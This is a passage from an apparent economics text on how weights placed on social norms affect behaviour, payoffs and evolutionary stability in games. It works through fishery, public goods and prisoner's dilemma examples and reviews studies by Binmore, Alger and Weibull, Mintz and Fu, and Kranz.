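Some critics accept that norms guide behaviour but deny that people get utility from following them. The game theorist Ken Binmore has argued that a norm's main function is to select an equilibrium in the repeated games of everyday life, where even selfish people have reasons to share and keep their word. People bring the habits they form there into the laboratory, so they start an unfamiliar game by doing what would work in everyday life, then adjust as they learn which choices earn them more. On this view, the penalty subtracted from utility describes a habit, and it will predict behaviour badly once people have had time to learn.

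A single choice can't show whether people follow a norm from habit or from conviction. The students in the bully game decided only once, and a habit of not taking other people's money would produce the same equal splits as a dislike of taking it. The ratings don't distinguish the two either, since people can know a rule well whatever their reason for following it.

Repeated play is more informative, and Kessler and Leider's results partly support each side. Average actions fell between the first five rounds and the last five in three of the four games, as Binmore would expect, but the gap between rounds with and without a handshake stayed about the same. Participants played both kinds of round in random order, so they had ample opportunity to discover that the agreement was unenforceable, yet they kept responding to it.

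Ten rounds may not be enough to break a lifelong habit. If the response to a handshake is a habit, it should fade over a hundred rounds with new partners, and faster when more money is at stake. If it comes from a stable weight on the norm, the response should persist even after everyone understands the game, though it may weaken if people feel bound only while they expect others to keep the agreement.

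## Does a greater weight on the norm make players better off, and can it survive?

Two users of the lake who both have a β of 3 take 35 units each and earn 1,750 each, while two selfish users take 40 each and earn 1,600. The first pair is better off even if the penalty counts as a loss. Each exceeds the norm of 30 by 5 units, which lowers their utility by 37.5 to 1,712.5, still above 1,600. At this lake, earnings and utility net of the penalty both keep rising as β grows.

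In the linear public goods game, the two measures can give different results. An example is the earlier game, with 20 tokens each, a return of 0.4 per token and a norm of contributing everything, but with the same β for all four players.

| β | Contribution | Earnings | Penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 23 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 26 | 3 | 23 |
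| 0.12 | 15 | 29 | 1.5 | 27.5 |

At a β of 0.03, the norm makes everybody feel bad without changing how they play. Between 0.03 and 0.045, the players earn more than a selfish group would but have lower utility. Whether to instil a β of 0.04 in a selfish group therefore depends on whether the aim is to raise earnings or utility.

If the penalty stands for guilt, there is a good case for counting it towards players' welfare. The people who gave up money to avoid Kessler and Leider's handshakes seem to have expected that breaking one would hurt. But choices alone can't show whether the penalty should count. Alger (2022) points out in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that economists don't take utility maximisation literally and use it only to describe what people choose. Suppose that players with a β of 0.04 feel no guilt, but get a pleasure from contributing that is worth 8 if they comply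 fully and shrinks to zero if they give nothing. If the pleasure function has the right curvature, they make the same choices as before, but their utility is 26.5 instead of 18.5. They are now better off than selfish players on either measure. To compare the welfare of people with different weights, a modeller needs evidence of how they feel, and none of the experiments described so far was designed to provide it.

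The effect on outsiders matters too. If the two lake users are instead firms in a cartel, restraint raises their joint profit by 300, from 3,200 to 3,500. But it also raises the price from 40 to 50, and their customers' surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, minus what they pay) falls by 750.

### When the norm is in the wrong place

At the lake, the norm of 30 is also the catch that earns the pair the most. Suppose the community instead settles on a stricter norm of 20. Two users with the same β now take

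x* = (120 + 20β)/(3 + β)

| β | Catch per user | Earnings | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,800 | 1,650 |
| 9 | 25 | 1,750 | 1,638 |
| Very large | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Earnings peak when β is 3. Above that, users catch too few fish to maximise their earnings, which fall towards those of selfish users as β grows without limit. With a norm of 10, earnings peak when β is 1.5 and drop below the selfish level once β passes 6. For any norm m below 30, earnings peak when β is 30/(30 − m).

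A norm that is too strict can make up for a weight that is too light. Users with a β of 3 always exceed the norm, so a norm of 20 brings them to exactly 30, whereas a norm of 30 leaves them at 35. They earn 50 more under the stricter norm, but they exceed it by 10 instead of 5, and their utility is 1,650 instead of 1,712.5. Whether they are better off again depends on whether we measure earnings or utility.

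Concern for other people's payoffs is safer in this respect. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) shows that altruism can lower a group's payoffs in a symmetric game only if the equilibrium is unstable. An altruist at the lake who values the other user's earnings as much as their own takes 30 and no less, because a smaller catch would not raise the pair's combined earnings. The norm penalty has no such limit, because it depends on the distance from m regardless of how m affects anyone's payoff.

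### Who earns more, the follower or the selfish player?

A weight on the norm can benefit a group when everyone has it and still be bad for the individual who has it. The table gives one player's material payoff against each kind of partner, both at the lake, where the norm is 30, and in the joint project, where the norm is 6 and efforts are strategic complements.

| Player and partner | Lake, β = 3 | Joint project, β = 1 |
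|---|---|---|
| Follower with follower | 1,750 | 34 |
| Selfish with follower | 1,878 | 30.4 |
| Follower with selfish | 1,444 | 26.2 |
| Selfish with selfish | 1,600 | 25 |

A player does better by being selfish at the lake and by following the norm in the joint project, whichever type the partner is. This is because the partner offsets a player's restraint at the lake but responds to effort in the project by working harder too. In the project, a norm-follower with a selfish partner earns less than the partner (26.2 against 30.4), but more than the follower would earn by being selfish too.

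How heavy a weight can survive in the joint project? Suppose everyone has a β of 5, so that each chooses 5 and earns 50. A newcomer with some other weight who ends up choosing x will meet a response of (10 + x)/3, and therefore earns

25 + 10x − x²

This is highest at x = 5, which is what the residents already do, so no other weight does better. Heavier weights are good for the group but easier to exploit. If players kept to the norm of 6, they would earn 61 each, but a selfish newcomer among them would earn 65.5.

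Researchers found the same pattern for altruism before anyone applied it to norms. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) let players choose rationally given their preferences, and found that which preferences earned the most depended on whether actions were complements or substitutes. Alger's review describes a later, more general result for players who put some weight, possibly negative, on the other player's payoff. If players can see each other's preferences, only altruists can be stable when actions are complements, and only spiteful players, who will give up some of their own payoff to make others worse off, can be stable when actions are substitutes.

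Evolution can favour spite even when it leaves everyone poorer, as Alger shows with an example of a shared fishery. Two people who care only about their own payoff each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, and values their own payoff minus half of the other's, that person puts in 4.52. The other anticipates this and cuts back to 3.87, and the spiteful person earns slightly more than 16. But once spite is common, spiteful people meet each other and earn only 14.8 each.

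### What if nobody can see the weight?

All of these payoffs assume that each player knows the other's weight or has had time to work it out. The result for the joint project depends entirely on that assumption. Suppose instead that people know the usual weight in the population but can't tell what their partner's weight is.

In a population of selfish players who do nothing, a rare follower with a β of 1 puts in an effort of 1.2. The partner doesn't respond, and the follower earns 22.1 instead of 25. A rare selfish player among followers who all choose 3 can choose 2.25 and earn 35.1, more than the followers' 34. So selfish players now earn more in the joint project as well. At the lake, a rare follower takes 34 beside a selfish user's 40 and earns 1,564. This is more than the 1,444 they earned when the partner could see their restraint and exploit it, but still less than 1,600.

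Kranz (2006), in *Moral Norms in a Partly Compliant Society*, gives the general reason. If players can't observe each other's types, a selfish player can always copy a norm follower and get the same average payoff, so the selfish player does at least as well. Alger reports a matching evolutionary result, that people who maximise their own payoff prevail when people meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences.

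Real life lies somewhere in between. Neighbours learn a lot about each other, and people prefer partners whose promises seem sincere. But a selfish person also gains by seeming sincere. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that motives are hard to see, so a reliable signal of them has to involve a sacrifice. The more easily people can fake a weight on the norm, the closer they are to the case in which selfishness wins.

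### Meeting one's own kind

Followers can survive without being recognised if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. In *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013), people meet in pairs and choose according to preferences that nobody else can see, and the preferences that lead to higher material payoffs spread. The index of assortativity is the probability that someone of a new and very rare type meets another of the same type. It is zero if people meet at random and one half between siblings.

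Alger and Weibull place almost no restrictions on which preferences may compete. The winner is a type they call *homo moralis*, with the utility

U = (1 − h)π(x, y) + hπ(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the player's material payoff from doing x when the partner does y, and π(x, x) is what they would get if the partner did x too. The weight h is the degree of morality. A player with h = 0 is selfish, and a player with h = 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did it. Alger and Weibull prove that, under some technical conditions, the type whose h equals the index of assortativity is stable against every type that would behave differently. A type with a single settled way of behaving is unstable if *homo moralis* with that h would not behave that way.

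At the lake, *homo moralis* takes 120/(3 + h), which falls from 40 for a selfish user (h = 0) to the norm of 30 (h = 1). When h is 3/7 the catch is 35, the same as for our norm-followers with a β of 3. Suppose everyone takes 35 and the index is 3/7. A rare selfish type then shares the lake with its own kind three times out of seven. Its members take 41.2 each and earn 1,696 on average, less than the residents' 1,750, because their losses from meeting each other outweigh their gains from meeting followers.

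So β can survive at the lake if it matches the index. The matching weight is 4h/(1 − h), which is 4 for siblings and zero for strangers who meet at random. This result only partly favours norm-followers, because the theorem identifies which behaviour survives, and many motives can produce that behaviour. For example, an altruist who gives the other user's earnings a weight of 3/7 would also take 35.

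A little assortativity may also have no effect. In a prisoner's dilemma that Alger and Weibull use, mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection 3, a lone defector 7 and a lone cooperator 2. Until h reaches one quarter, *Homo moralis* defects every time, as a selfish player does, so evolution has no difference in behaviour to act on. *Homo moralis* cooperates every time only when h is at least two thirds.

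#### Morality or altruism?

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute that the theorem shows morality beats altruism wherever the two lead to different behaviour. They don't dispute the proof, but they found a loophole in the definition of stability, which requires a type to out-earn newcomers in every equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium of the kind the model allows, so there are no payoffs to compare, and *homo moralis* counts as stable by default.

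Akdeniz and her co-authors tried to close the loophole by letting players randomise or take different roles. One way of doing this leaves *homo moralis* behaving differently from an altruist, but then altruists can invade. The other way protects *homo moralis* from invasion, but every equilibrium between two of them is then also an equilibrium between two altruists. I think this seriously weakens the claim that evolution favours moral reasoning as such. It doesn't support the claim that evolution favours selfishness, which still loses to both when players meet their own type often enough.

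### Four norms in one model

Mintz and Fu (2024), in *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior*, ask which norms can spread without any such sorting. Their players choose how often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma so as to maximise

(1 − v) × material payoff + v × norm score

but they reproduce according to material payoff alone. A positive v can therefore only make a player's own choice less profitable, given what the partner is doing. The norm score takes one of four forms:

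| Norm | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Compassion | A higher payoff for the partner |
| Universalizability | A higher payoff if both players did the same |
| Reciprocity | Being close to the partner's rate of cooperation |
| Equity | Having a payoff close to the partner's |

Compassion and universalizability led to cooperation in a wide range of games, but reciprocity and equity did not. With the formulas Mintz and Fu chose, equity is reciprocity with a harsher penalty. Both norms give a player a reason to match a cooperative partner but never to cooperate more than the partner does, so nobody starts cooperating in a population of defectors. A norm of following other people's behaviour also fails to start cooperation there.

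Compassion succeeds because of players with middling values of v. In the game that Mintz and Fu use to compare the norms, players with a v below 0.3 always defect and those with a v above 0.6 always cooperate. Those in between cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. While everybody is defecting, all players with a v up to 0.6 behave the same way, so middling values can build up by chance. When an unconditional cooperator appears, players with middling values reward the cooperator and go on punishing defectors.

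Mintz and Fu's players can't see each other's v, but they can see each other's strategies and adjust to them, which lets a cooperator get a better response than a defector. In practice, this is much closer to the case of visible weights, so their result need not contradict the finding that selfishness wins when weights are hidden.

The mechanism also works only in some games. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the people in the middle would cooperate with defectors and cheat cooperators. Mintz and Fu conclude that compassion can't promote cooperation in games of that kind.

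In Mintz and Fu's simulations, universalizability let cooperation invade in more games than compassion did. They attribute this to a wider middle group, but their formulas give a narrower one, which in the same game runs only from a v of 0.75 to 0.86. The simulation result may well be right, but it needs another explanation.

### Which norm serves the people who follow it?

Kranz assumes that a fixed share of people, the compliers, always follow the norm, while the rest maximise their own payoffs. One can think of compliers as having a penalty so large that breaking the norm is never worthwhile. Kranz then asks which norm compliers should follow, and calls a norm "complier optimal" if it gives them the highest average payoff, given how selfish people will respond to it.

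Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and suppose that a fifth of the population are compliers.

| Norm | Compliers earn | Selfish players earn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.56 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A utilitarian would tell compliers to cooperate because this raises the average payoff, but the compliers would bear the loss while everyone else benefited. Under Kranz's criterion, compliers should cooperate only if they make up more than a third of the population. If the players move one after the other, a fifth is enough, because a complier who moves second can choose to cooperate only with those who have already cooperated.

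Compliers may also do better with a norm that tells them to punish. In one of Kranz's examples, two players can each put one unit of money into a project that returns 0.75 to both. Contributors can threaten to punish a partner who keeps the money, at a cost to themselves equal to the damage they inflict, but one time in five the punishment hits a partner who did contribute. When fewer than about 14 percent of people are compliers, their best norm is to contribute nothing. Between 14 and 81 percent, it is to contribute and threaten a punishment just large enough to make selfish players contribute too. Above 81 percent, it is to contribute without punishing, because free-riders are so rare that tolerating them costs less than punishing contributors by mistake.

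These norms spread in the model because communities have different norms and people are free to move to whichever one they expect to earn more in. Kranz proves that compliers then end up with the payoff that the complier-optimal norm would give them in the society as a whole. If a community's norm is too demanding, its followers leave, and the selfish residents who benefited from their compliance have a reason to leave too.

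This explains which norms survive better than it explains why the people who follow them survive, because Kranz's compliers never turn selfish, even when they learn that selfish people earn more. Other models relax the link between earnings and survival. In the model by Zimmaro and colleagues, players imitate those with higher utility, not higher earnings, so a follower who earns less can still win imitators by getting enough satisfaction from the norm. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes Gavrilets and Richerson's finding that a capacity to internalise norms can evolve when groups face shared dangers or fight their neighbours.

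Kranz does cite an experiment in which norm followers persisted despite earning less. Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a public goods game with punishment and one without, and almost everyone moved to the one with punishment. Over 40 percent of the people there paid to punish those who hadn't contributed, although people who left the punishing to others earned more.
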